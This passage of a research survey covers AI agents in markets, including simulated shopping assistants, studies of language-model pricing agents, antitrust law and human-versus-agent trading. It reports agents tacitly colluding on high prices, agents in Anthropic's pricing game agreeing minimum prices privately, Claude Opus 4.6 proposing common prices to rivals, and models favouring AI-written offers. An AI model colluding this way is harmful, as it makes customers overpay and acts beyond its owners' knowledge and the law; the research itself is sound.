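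The simulated renters were also unlike most people. They read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas between 0.1% and 1% of online shoppers in a field study opened a software licence. But they often failed to act, cancelling the extra in time in only 36% of rentals. An assistant raised this to 97%. On about one day in six, a renter without an assistant did not get a car and had to take a taxi. Avoiding those taxi fares accounts for $3.7 of the $8.7 saving. People who need a car probably forget to book one less often than the simulated renters did, so the remaining $5.0 may be closer to what they would save.

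Real sellers might also resist more. Few sellers in the simulation made cancellation harder, but a firm that depends on the fee would have good reason to. When a seller accepted cancellations only by telephone, the assistants' success rate dropped to 13%.

### Who gains, and what changes with the model

The four simulations measure different things, so their figures can't be combined. The simulations can still be compared on who gains, how concentrated sales become and which results depend on the model.

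| Simulation | Who gains | Concentration | What changes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and contractors (Bansal and colleagues) | Customers whose agents ask the right questions, and businesses that reply first | Sales go to the fastest of several similar businesses | Resistance to manipulation and the harm from long lists, but every working model favoured the first offer |
| Freelance work (Chiu and colleagues) | Clients, when pay depends on quality or agents can see past prices | High if all jobs need one skill, low if there are many niches | Each model's share of the work |
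| Expert services (Erlei and Meub) | Buyers if sellers have instructions to be fair | About three of four buyers choose the same seller | Unknown, because only GPT-5.1 took part |
| Car rental (Huang and Xiao) | Renters with an assistant | Not measured | Whether sellers keep charging fees, and so possibly whether bystanders pay more |

Sales can also concentrate because customers remember what worked. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users choosing among AI systems to answer factual questions. After a correct answer, a user became more likely to choose the same system again. Qwen3 was the most accurate system and would have received 29% of the questions if shares had matched accuracy. It received 36% when it entered halfway through, but 58% over the same period when it had been there from the start. Entering early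 therefore gave it a large advantage, although each figure comes from a tiny market.

These markets became more concentrated when a new competitor entered. A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and seven equal competitors score 1,429. Qwen3's entry raised the score from 1,941 to 2,430, because it took more market share from the weaker systems than from the strongest. *Market-Bench* (2026) describes a similar split in a trading simulation with 20 agents, where a few agents kept adding to their capital while most struggled to break even. That simulation lasted only six steps, so it does not show whether the leaders would have stayed ahead.

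Simulated markets can also fail in ways that ordinary markets don't. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) ran double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. When people trade this way, the price usually settles close to the level where supply equals demand. Prices in markets of language-model agents were further from that level. A strange price in a simulation may therefore come from a weakness of the agents rather than from the rule the researchers wanted to test.

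In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a rule to protect buyers seemed to work well, but much of the effect depended on how the researchers had set up the agents. Giving sellers stronger incentives to earn a profit did not consistently raise their profits, so the simulated sellers were not behaving like businesses. The paper recommends checking that sellers respond to incentives before drawing any conclusion about a rule.

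Huang and Xiao followed much of this advice by measuring their agents first and fixing their forecast in advance. The simulated renters failed one of the planned checks because they read too much, so Huang and Xiao limited their conclusions to markets with customers of that kind. Results that follow from a market's rules depend less on how realistic the agents are. For example, when every job needed the same skill, work became concentrated among a few agents even when the agents acted at random.

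## Price setting by competing agents: simulations, field data and law

On the simulated freelance platform, agents that could see one another's prices undercut each other. Visible prices can also keep prices high, because a seller gains little from a price cut that competitors see and match at once. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Unlike strategic delegation, tacit collusion doesn't require an owner to commit an agent to high prices in advance.

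### When high prices can last

Suppose several importers sell identical lamps that cost them $8 each. Customers buy 1,000 lamps a week at any price up to $12, always from the cheapest importer, and importers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. If the importers competed for only one week, any price clearly above $8 would be unstable, because one of them could take the whole market by charging a cent less. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and in theory two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost.

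But the importers compete every week. Suppose each of n importers charges $12 as long as all the others do, and charges $8 forever once anyone has undercut. At $12, they earn a total of $4,000 a week, or $4,000/n each. An importer that cuts its price by a cent earns almost $4,000 that week and nothing afterwards.

Its best choice depends on d, the weight it puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. If d is 0.9, a dollar next week is worth 90 cents now and a dollar the week after is worth 81 cents. A dollar every week is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). Keeping the price at $12 is therefore at least as good as cutting it if

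(4,000/n) × 1/(1 − d) ≥ 4,000, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum value of d is one half with two importers, two thirds with three, and seven eighths with eight. High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose, while undercutting still wins the whole market.

Fast repricing has the opposite effect. An importer that cuts its price keeps the whole market for a year if competitors can respond only next year, but for just a day if they can respond tomorrow. The table assumes that sellers value a profit a year from now at 80% of the same profit today.

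| How often sellers can change their prices | Weight d on the next period | Most sellers that can sustain the high price |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.80 | 5 |
| Once a month | 0.9816 | 54 |
| Once a day | 0.99939 | About 1,600 |

Competitors also have to notice the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for two sellers when a rival detects a price cut only with probability q. For the identical lamps, the formula becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + q), so d must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices every cut and at least 0.91 if it notices one in ten. Software that reads competitors' listings every few minutes makes high prices easier to sustain because it detects more cuts and responds to them sooner.

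This shows only that high prices can last. Three importers that charge $8 forever are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. The theory does not predict which outcome a given pricing method will produce, so researchers turned to simulations.

### From trial and error to language models

The best-known early simulations used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs could learn to charge high prices without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts that the programs punished a competitor's price cut with several periods of lower prices, and that the punishment gradually faded. But the programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

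Most learning programs do not collude when goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes every sale, which is the hardest case for collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in every combination. Of the 21 pairings that left out one stubborn method, 20 ended close to the competitive price. Programs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to get there, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

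Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, and the plans it had written in the previous period. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nothing suggested cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

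Each product cost its seller $1. Because the two products were not perfect substitutes, the competitive price was $1.47, while a monopolist selling both would have charged $1.92. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One reminded the agents that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and led to an average price of $1.69. The other, which repeated that profit was the goal, led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopolist's, and to profits close to a monopoly's.

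The agents' written plans suggest a reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these worries affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more than without the change.

The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

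### What agents do when they can talk

In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents bought the same goods at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

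When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. Matching alone would not prove collusion, because competing sellers of identical goods should also end up at the same price. How far the price stayed above 10 would be more telling, but Anthropic's account of the game does not give that figure. The agreed minimum prices are therefore stronger evidence of collusion than the matching.

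A similar case arose in a test by Andon Labs in which AI agents run vending businesses. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked." The importer would want to find such a message before a competition authority did.

### How easily the high prices break down

In most of these experiments, the sellers were copies of one model with the same instructions, but real competitors differ more. Keppo and colleagues therefore varied one thing at a time in a market with the same costs and demand as Fish and colleagues'. They used an open model from DeepSeek and ran each arrangement ten times. "Patient" agents were told to give the next period's profit a weight of 0.95.

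| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to ignore the future | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
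| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Differences in patience and in access to data lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but differences in ability did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Customers may therefore not get competitive prices in a market with both strong and weak agents.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that additional sellers break up collusion, but they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By that measure, three, four and five agents raised prices by 36%, 11% and 3%. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, and the table adjusts for this. With the adjustment, four agents kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did, and three agents charged what a monopolist would. Five agents did not settle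 on a price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest final price was well above the competitive level.

When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The two never settled on a common price, probably because Q-learning doesn't interpret a high price as a signal to cooperate.

Instructions also affect prices, but not always as their author expects. When Fish and colleagues added that earlier profit is always better than later profit, prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, two agents told to give future profit no weight priced competitively. A firm is unlikely to give that instruction, since it would also rule out investing in customer loyalty. Agents also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, which an honest firm could use. Asking the model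 whether it would help sellers collude is no safeguard, since GPT-4 told a user that it would not, although agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in the experiment.

How a firm connects a model to its shop can determine whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in the market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. In the first, agents read the full record of their own and their rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Two such agents could keep prices high. In the second, agents saw a summary of how profitable their own prices had been and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

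In some markets where agents with different arrangements competed, prices never settled. One agent held a high price, the other sold just below it, and the high-priced agent occasionally cut its price to win back some customers. Both prices could stay above cost. An authority that inspected only the models and their instructions would miss the cause of this pattern.

Fast repricing also weakens the protection that new sellers normally give customers against high prices. Suppose the lamp importers share a profit of $4,000 a week at a price of $12, before the $500 a week that each spends to stay in business. New importers gain by entering until there are eight. With daily repricing, eight sellers can easily sustain the high price. The profit then goes to extra offices and websites, while customers still pay $12. An entrant helps customers only if it undercuts the others, for example because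 it has lower costs or wants to become known quickly.

### When some sellers set their own prices

A person who sets prices by hand can do more to break up collusion than another agent would. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses a market with N sellers, where prices run from 0 to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller takes every sale. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which can keep the price at 1. One owner then switches off their agent and sets prices by hand.

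The person follows a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns on average about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rivals. A shopkeeper who tries different prices and moves towards the profitable ones might come close to this.

If the seller earned no more than the median seller before the switch, the average market price then falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N.

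| Sellers | Highest average price after one seller switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

The limit exists because the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can earn more by changing its strategy. Suppose eight agents share the market at a price of 1, so that each earns an eighth. A person who searches for good prices captures a substantial part of the available profit, however many competitors there are. If the price stayed near 1, that part would be worth more than an eighth, and an agent would gain by switching to the same kind of search. The other agents' strategies must therefore already include lowering their prices in response, which makes the switch unprofitable.

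Agents can deter each other from undercutting by threatening to cut the price to 1/N, where N is the number of sellers, rather than to zero. Suppose all the agents charge 1 until anyone undercuts, and 1/N from then on. With eight sellers, an agent that undercuts gains at first but then earns at most about 1/8 a round, which is no more than it earned before. If a person undercuts despite the threat, the price is still about 0.125.

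Several people have a larger effect. The limit is 0.74 with two people, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five. These figures hold for any number of agents and any strategies they use.

However, the price can stay high in a market of any size if the agents can tell which seller is a person and choose their strategies accordingly. The result also depends on the person looking for profitable prices, since a shopkeeper who copies the going price helps to keep it high. Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect mixed markets to be more competitive, but the size of the effect in a real market depends on how people there set prices.

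### Petrol stations and other field data

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all of a station's local competitors had adopted pricing software. Better demand tracking alone can't easily explain this, since a station could profit from it even as the only adopter. The pattern fits the idea that the software raises prices by weakening competition.

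It also fits Collina and colleagues' result, but only loosely. In a market with two stations, their limit would allow a price of up to 0.85 after one station stopped using an agent, so it does not explain why margins would not rise at all when only one of two neighbours adopts software. Perhaps the neighbour without software was too slow to follow a price increase, which made raising prices first unprofitable.

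Pricing software has since become common in other industries. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that AI pricing jobs had grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010. Firms that adopted AI pricing also had faster growth in markups, the gap between price and cost. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the petrol stations provide, because markups also rise when firms use software to find customers who will pay more, and successful firms may adopt AI pricing sooner.

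The evidence against language models has so far come from simulations, and the field evidence concerns pricing software more generally, so neither shows how language models affect prices in real markets. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

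### Agreements between competitors

Whether a price breaks competition law depends less on how high it is than on how the sellers arrived at it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms to fix prices, and California's Cartwright Act covers similar conduct. If two importers agree to charge $12, they break the law whether a clerk or an AI agent changes the price on the website.

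Daniel Glad, who oversees criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned firms not to blame their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September he told firms to check what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go and whether competitors' private information is being pooled.

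The minimum prices in Anthropic's game look like an agreement, but no person made it. If two importers' agents did the same without their owners' knowledge, a court would have to decide whether the firms had agreed to anything. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* points out that attributing intent to such a system in the usual sense may be impossible. A written record of the agents' messages would at least make the case easier to investigate than if prices were the only evidence.

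### Shared pricing software

Competitors can also coordinate through a supplier without speaking to one another. For example, ten importers might send their current sales and planned prices to one software company, which uses the others' confidential data to recommend a price to each.

Two American appeals courts have reached different results in cases about casino hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint against hotels in Las Vegas. On July 29, 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the Third Circuit revived a complaint against hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm go forward.

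The guests who sued in Atlantic City alleged that the hotels gave a common platform current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that such a claim can go forward if the software pools competitors' private data, but not otherwise. The Atlantic City ruling concerned only whether the complaint was good enough to proceed, so the guests still have to prove their case. In a criminal trial, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

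The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, also limits the use of private data. It prohibits RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, as the department explains in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old, and must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, as MLex reported in *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

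Keppo and colleagues see their data-access result as support for this approach. The comparison is loose because they hid past prices from only one of two sellers, while the settlement restricts private data for all of RealPage's customers. The settlement also leaves public prices visible, and those were enough to sustain high prices in the experiments.

California has gone further with a law specifically on "common" pricing algorithms, in force since January 1, 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines these as algorithms that have two or more users and use competitors' data. The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits users and distributors from coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

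Two importers that rent the same general-purpose model and let it read competitors' listings might be using a common algorithm under that definition. That alone would not be illegal, because a violation also requires an agreement or coercion. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the Cartwright Act now only has to make an agreement plausible, and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

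A federal court has blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting algorithms, which may make it harder for other states to regulate such software. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes the decision as a constitutional complication for efforts to police automated pricing.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a formal agreement. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* explains that in the Eturas case, firms that used a shared computer system risked liability for such coordination unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. The European Commission has confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Freshfields' *EU Steps Up on Algorithmic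 Pricing Cartels*.

### Independent agents that reach the same price

The hardest case for the law is the one in most of the simulations. Each importer runs its own agent, gives it only public information and tells it to maximise profit. The agents learn that price cuts provoke retaliation, and all of them charge $12. Customers pay as much as they would under a cartel, but nobody has agreed to anything.

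The Sherman Act requires an agreement, so high parallel prices alone do not violate it. California's new rules do not prohibit them either, since a private agent with one user is not a common algorithm, and even a common algorithm is illegal only with an agreement or coercion. Fish and colleagues call high parallel pricing without an agreement the most challenging form of algorithmic collusion to regulate.

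EU law is broader but leaves a similar doubt. Linsey McCallum, a senior competition official at the Commission, has said that enforcers do not have to show an "agreement" between two parties, and that a large-scale check of pricing algorithms found some red flags. But according to MLex, it is still an open question whether rules written for cartels between people can also catch tacit collusion by algorithms. The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has called for "serious reflections" on the risk that AI agents will collude on their own initiative (MLex, *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*).

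A ban on high parallel prices would be hard to apply, because importers also raise prices together when freight costs rise. A rule about how firms set up their agents might be easier to enforce. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest one such rule, a limit on how often agents may change prices and how much of their rivals' price history they see. But it is difficult to hide prices from sellers while letting customers compare them, and a limit on price changes would also slow down price cuts.

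## Experiments: people competing against agents

When a person without an agent competes against one, the agent may judge prices better, act sooner or make more attempts. The buyer choosing between them may also favour offers written by an AI. These advantages need different remedies. A market that allows more time for replies would help people who lose because they are slow, but those who bargain badly need help with bargaining.

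### People and programs in one market

The oldest evidence comes from financial trading. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), by Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro of IBM, reports the first experiments in which people and software traded in the same market. The market was a double auction like those on most stock exchanges, where a trade happens as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's. Each trader had private limits on what they could pay or accept.

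The agents followed one of two simple strategies. Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP) starts with a profit margin and adjusts it after seeing which prices other traders accept. The other strategy uses recent trades to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose a unit is worth $12 to the agent, a bid of $9 has a 50% chance of being accepted, and a bid of $10 has a 90% chance. The expected gains are $1.50 and $1.80, so the agent bids $10.

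*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a later review, summarises IBM's six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and agents. The agents did better in all six, earning an average of 10,381 points, 41% more than the people's average of 7,358.

That figure probably exaggerates the agents' advantage. The researchers compared each group's earnings with what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. The agents earned 102.6% of that benchmark and the people 87.6%, so the agents did 17% better by this measure. The smaller gap suggests that the agents started with more profitable limits. The agents could exceed 100% because they bought below the equilibrium price or sold above it, at the expense of the traders on the other side.

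The result surprised the IBM team, because people trading only with people and agents trading only with agents had both come close to the highest possible total earnings. Speed was one possible cause. In five of the six experiments, the agents acted about once a second and reacted to every new price. In the other, they acted about once every five seconds and reacted only to completed trades. These slower agents still earned more than the people, so speed was probably not the only cause, although a single slow experiment is weak evidence.

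Ten years later, *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) repeated the test with better-matched traders. Six people and six agents took part in each of nine experiments, and each person had the same limits as one of the agents. On average, the agents earned 20% more than the people. They earned 9% more with ZIP, 23% more with a second strategy and 27% more with a third, called Adaptive Aggressive. The differences suggest that an agent's strategy matters as well as its speed, but each strategy was tested in only three experiments.

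De Luca and Cliff attribute the agents' success to their exploiting human errors. None of the participants had worked in electronic trading, and their briefing and practice usually took less than half an hour. Professional traders might have made fewer errors.

### When speed works against the agent

A larger experiment shows that speed can also be a disadvantage. In *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023), 746 students traded in markets with ZIP agents that were either fast, acting about once a second, or slow, acting about every five seconds. In some markets, all the sellers were agents and all six buyers were people. The table compares the share of the possible surplus these agents captured with the share captured by human sellers in the same position.

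| Number of sellers | Human sellers | Slow agents | Fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Two | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% |
| One | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% |

The fast agents did badly because they conceded too quickly. A ZIP seller that fails to find a buyer lowers its price and tries again. If it does this every second, it can cut its price several times while a person is still deciding, so the human buyers gained by waiting. Even a fast agent with no competitors sold far too cheaply. Fast agents also conceded too quickly when buying, capturing 17.5% of the surplus when they faced six human sellers, compared with 50.2% for human buyers.

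Only the fast agents reacted to rejected offers, so the difference between fast and slow agents is not purely one of speed. Peng and colleagues followed IBM's design here. A fast agent that ignored rejections might have held its price.

In markets with three people and three agents on each side, the effect of the agents' speed depended on whether they were buying or selling. Fast agents earned 35.8 points more per trading period than human buyers when they bought, but 29.2 points less than human sellers when they sold. Across both roles, people and fast agents each earned about half the total, while slow agents earned slightly less than people. The study therefore reproduced only part of IBM's result.

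People also learned to trade against the agents. In the study's fitted trend, the fast buyers' lead fell from about 68 points in the first period to about 4 in the eighth and last. An experiment that ended after two periods would have made the agents look much stronger. But the ZIP agents kept the same basic rules throughout, and people may find it harder to catch up with an agent whose owner replaces its model or rewrites its instructions.

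### What people believe about their opponent

People may also compete differently when they know an opponent is a machine. In an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt that the review describes, some people knew that programs were trading in their market and others did not. Markets with programs were more efficient than all-human markets when people knew about the programs, and less efficient when they did not.

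Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of its description. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain to play 30 rounds of an auction against the same opponent. In each round, players competed for 100 points, raising their bids in steps of five, and only the player who was behind could give up. Both players then paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

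This rule makes it tempting to keep bidding. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only five by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice, so bids can climb well above the value of the prize. Even with moderate bids, the two players together can pay more than the prize is worth. If one wins with a bid of 55 and the other stopped one step behind at 50, they have paid 105 points for a prize of 100.

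Participants faced another person, an agent trained to imitate human bidding, or an agent trained to favour the choices that had earned people the most. Beforehand, they read that their opponent was one of these types, that it was one of two types with equal probability, or just that they had "an opponent". Some descriptions referred to an agent only as "an AI". Every description was true, and the researchers paired most of them with more than one type of opponent so that they could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent's actual type.

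| Difference between groups | Change in the median closing price, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| Facing either agent instead of a person | −9.3% |
| Reading that the opponent was or might be a person | +6.7% |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate people | +0.3%, could be chance |
| Reading that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2%, could be chance |

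The description of the opponent therefore mattered about as much as the opponent itself. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but it leaves open how to describe the system, which a competitor could exploit. If an importer's rivals have to pay for their bids even when they lose, the importer has a reason to advertise its agent as an optimal bidder, even if the agent is no better than a person.

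Ferraz and Houf could not establish why the descriptions had these effects. People who read that they might face an optimising AI raised their own bid less often when they were already ahead, perhaps because putting pressure on such an opponent seemed futile. Beliefs about whether the opponent was an AI cannot easily explain the results on their own. After the last round, 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61% of those who had been told in the instructions that their opponent was a person. But they made these guesses after 30 rounds of play, so the guesses may not match what they believed while bidding.

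Despite the lower prices, both players finished with more points than they started with in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. The best way for both to profit is to take turns. One player bids five, the other gives up at once, and they swap roles in the next round. Over 30 rounds, each would earn 1,425 points. Some human pairs reached such a truce, but pairs with an agent rarely did.

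The agents' design helps explain this. An agent never gave up when it was only one step behind, so a person who opened with a bid of five could not win the round unless they raised it again before the agent replied. The agents had also learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which ended with both players ahead. Ferraz and Houf therefore warn that the effect of facing an agent applies to the agents they built, not to machines in general. Other researchers have built machines that cooperate well with people.

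These agents didn't clearly outplay people either. Each type won about half of its rounds, and the median agent of each type lost points overall. The optimising agents averaged a gain of 171 points only because a minority did very well. They had no speed advantage because the researchers made them respond at a human pace.

The prize was worth only 20 pence, and a player with a negative total simply received no bonus, so someone far behind had little to lose by bidding recklessly. A firm bidding its own money would have more reason to stop.

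The opponents in these trading and auction experiments were programs built for one task, not language models, and most followed rules that a person could learn to exploit. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would do against current general-purpose agents, which can plan and argue in addition to naming prices. Results also depend on the structure of the game. In *Choose Your Agent*, where agents could profit only from exchanges that other players accepted, people without an agent gained along with everyone else.

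### When an AI chooses between offers

A person can also lose without facing an agent directly, if a customer's AI prefers offers written by other AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. For each item, they paired a description by a person with one by a language model, then asked a model which item it would recommend. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

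A model might prefer AI-written text because it is better, so the researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose. Six assistants judged each type of item, without knowing which texts came from a model. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
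|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Both advertisements in each product pair described the same item. If two importers sold identical lamps, one using an advertisement written by GPT-4 and the other using one written by a person, these averages imply that the importer using GPT-4 would win 36 of every 100 customers who chose for themselves and 89 of every 100 who let a model choose. Customers would get the same lamp either way, so they would have little reason to correct the bias, and the importer with the human-written advertisement would bear the loss.

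The evidence for papers and films is weaker because people also favoured GPT-4's summaries of them, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. For films, the models were also given only the title and year, whereas for products and papers they were given a list of the product's features or the text of the paper. Their film summaries could therefore cover different parts of the plot from the human ones.

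The human comparison is also limited, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Six judges for each type of item are too few to represent customers in general. The judges could also answer that they had no preference, while the models were told to recommend one item. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the bias may have changed. Still, the gap of 53 percentage points for products is too large to dismiss as a difference in how the researchers asked the question.

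Yu (2025) objects in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models may not have recognised AI authorship, since nothing identified the writer. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept in *Reply to Yu et al* that the models may be reacting to style. They argue that the effect on people is the same, because a model that treats a certain style as a sign of a better product puts anyone who writes differently at a disadvantage. They add that many of the product descriptions were probably written by professionals, so the models were not just rejecting careless writing.

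If each model favoured its own writing, a seller would need a different advertisement for every model that customers use. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether models do favour their own writing. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models, and how much each model liked AI-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The margin of error runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so the difference could be zero. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of ten points. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

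A seller may therefore need only one AI-written advertisement, and it need not come from the same model the customer uses. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this help a tax on people who would otherwise write their own. The cost is small for a single advertisement, but it also falls on people who write well enough to sell to human customers without help.

The order of the texts could matter as much as who wrote them. Żatuchin found records of which position the model chose for 27 combinations of writer and chooser. In the median combination, the model chose the same position for 40% of items even after the researchers swapped the texts, so order decided those choices. Some models favoured the first position and others the second. Showing both orders prevents this habit from favouring either writer on average, but it can hide how strongly a model prefers one writer. For example, a model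 that picks the first text for 80% of items regardless of content, and the AI-written text for 90% of the rest, will choose AI-written text only 58% of the time overall.

The tests also leave out price, so they do not show whether a model would recommend a $10 lamp with a polished description over the same lamp for $9 with a plain one. If it would, the customer would pay $1 more than necessary and the cheaper seller would lose a sale. The experiments did not include job applications either, where a similar preference could harm an applicant much more than a lost sale harms a seller.

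### Which disadvantages an agent would remove

A person who could use an agent of their own would escape some of these disadvantages but not others.

| Advantage of the agent | Closest test | Effect of giving the person an agent too |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | De Luca and Cliff gave people and agents the same limits, but the agents were also faster | Removes the disadvantage only if the two agents are about equally capable |
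| Speed | Peng and colleagues compared fast and slow agents, which also reacted to different events | Removes the disadvantage in a race to reply, if the new agent is as fast |
| Volume | None of these experiments | Evens out the chances, but creates more offers for someone to read |
| Biased selection | Laurito and colleagues changed who described an item and kept the item the same | Probably removes it, but so does having a model rewrite the offer |

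Skill is the hardest disadvantage to remove by giving people agents. In Project Deal, where everyone had an agent, people with the weaker model still got worse prices. A poor bargainer may gain little from using a poor agent, and would do better to bargain in person if the agent concedes as readily as the fast ZIP agents did.

Agents' speed is easier to deal with, because a platform can hold all offers until a deadline so that responding faster brings no advantage. This does not require giving anyone an agent, but it would not help where conditions change by the second, as in much financial trading.

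Volume has been tested the least. The experiments by IBM and by De Luca and Cliff used equal numbers of people and agents, and in Ferraz and Houf's auction each person faced a single opponent. Outside the laboratory, an agent can search and apply far more widely than a person. *Agentic markets* lists the ability to process large sets of alternatives among the features of AI agents that matter most for electronic markets.

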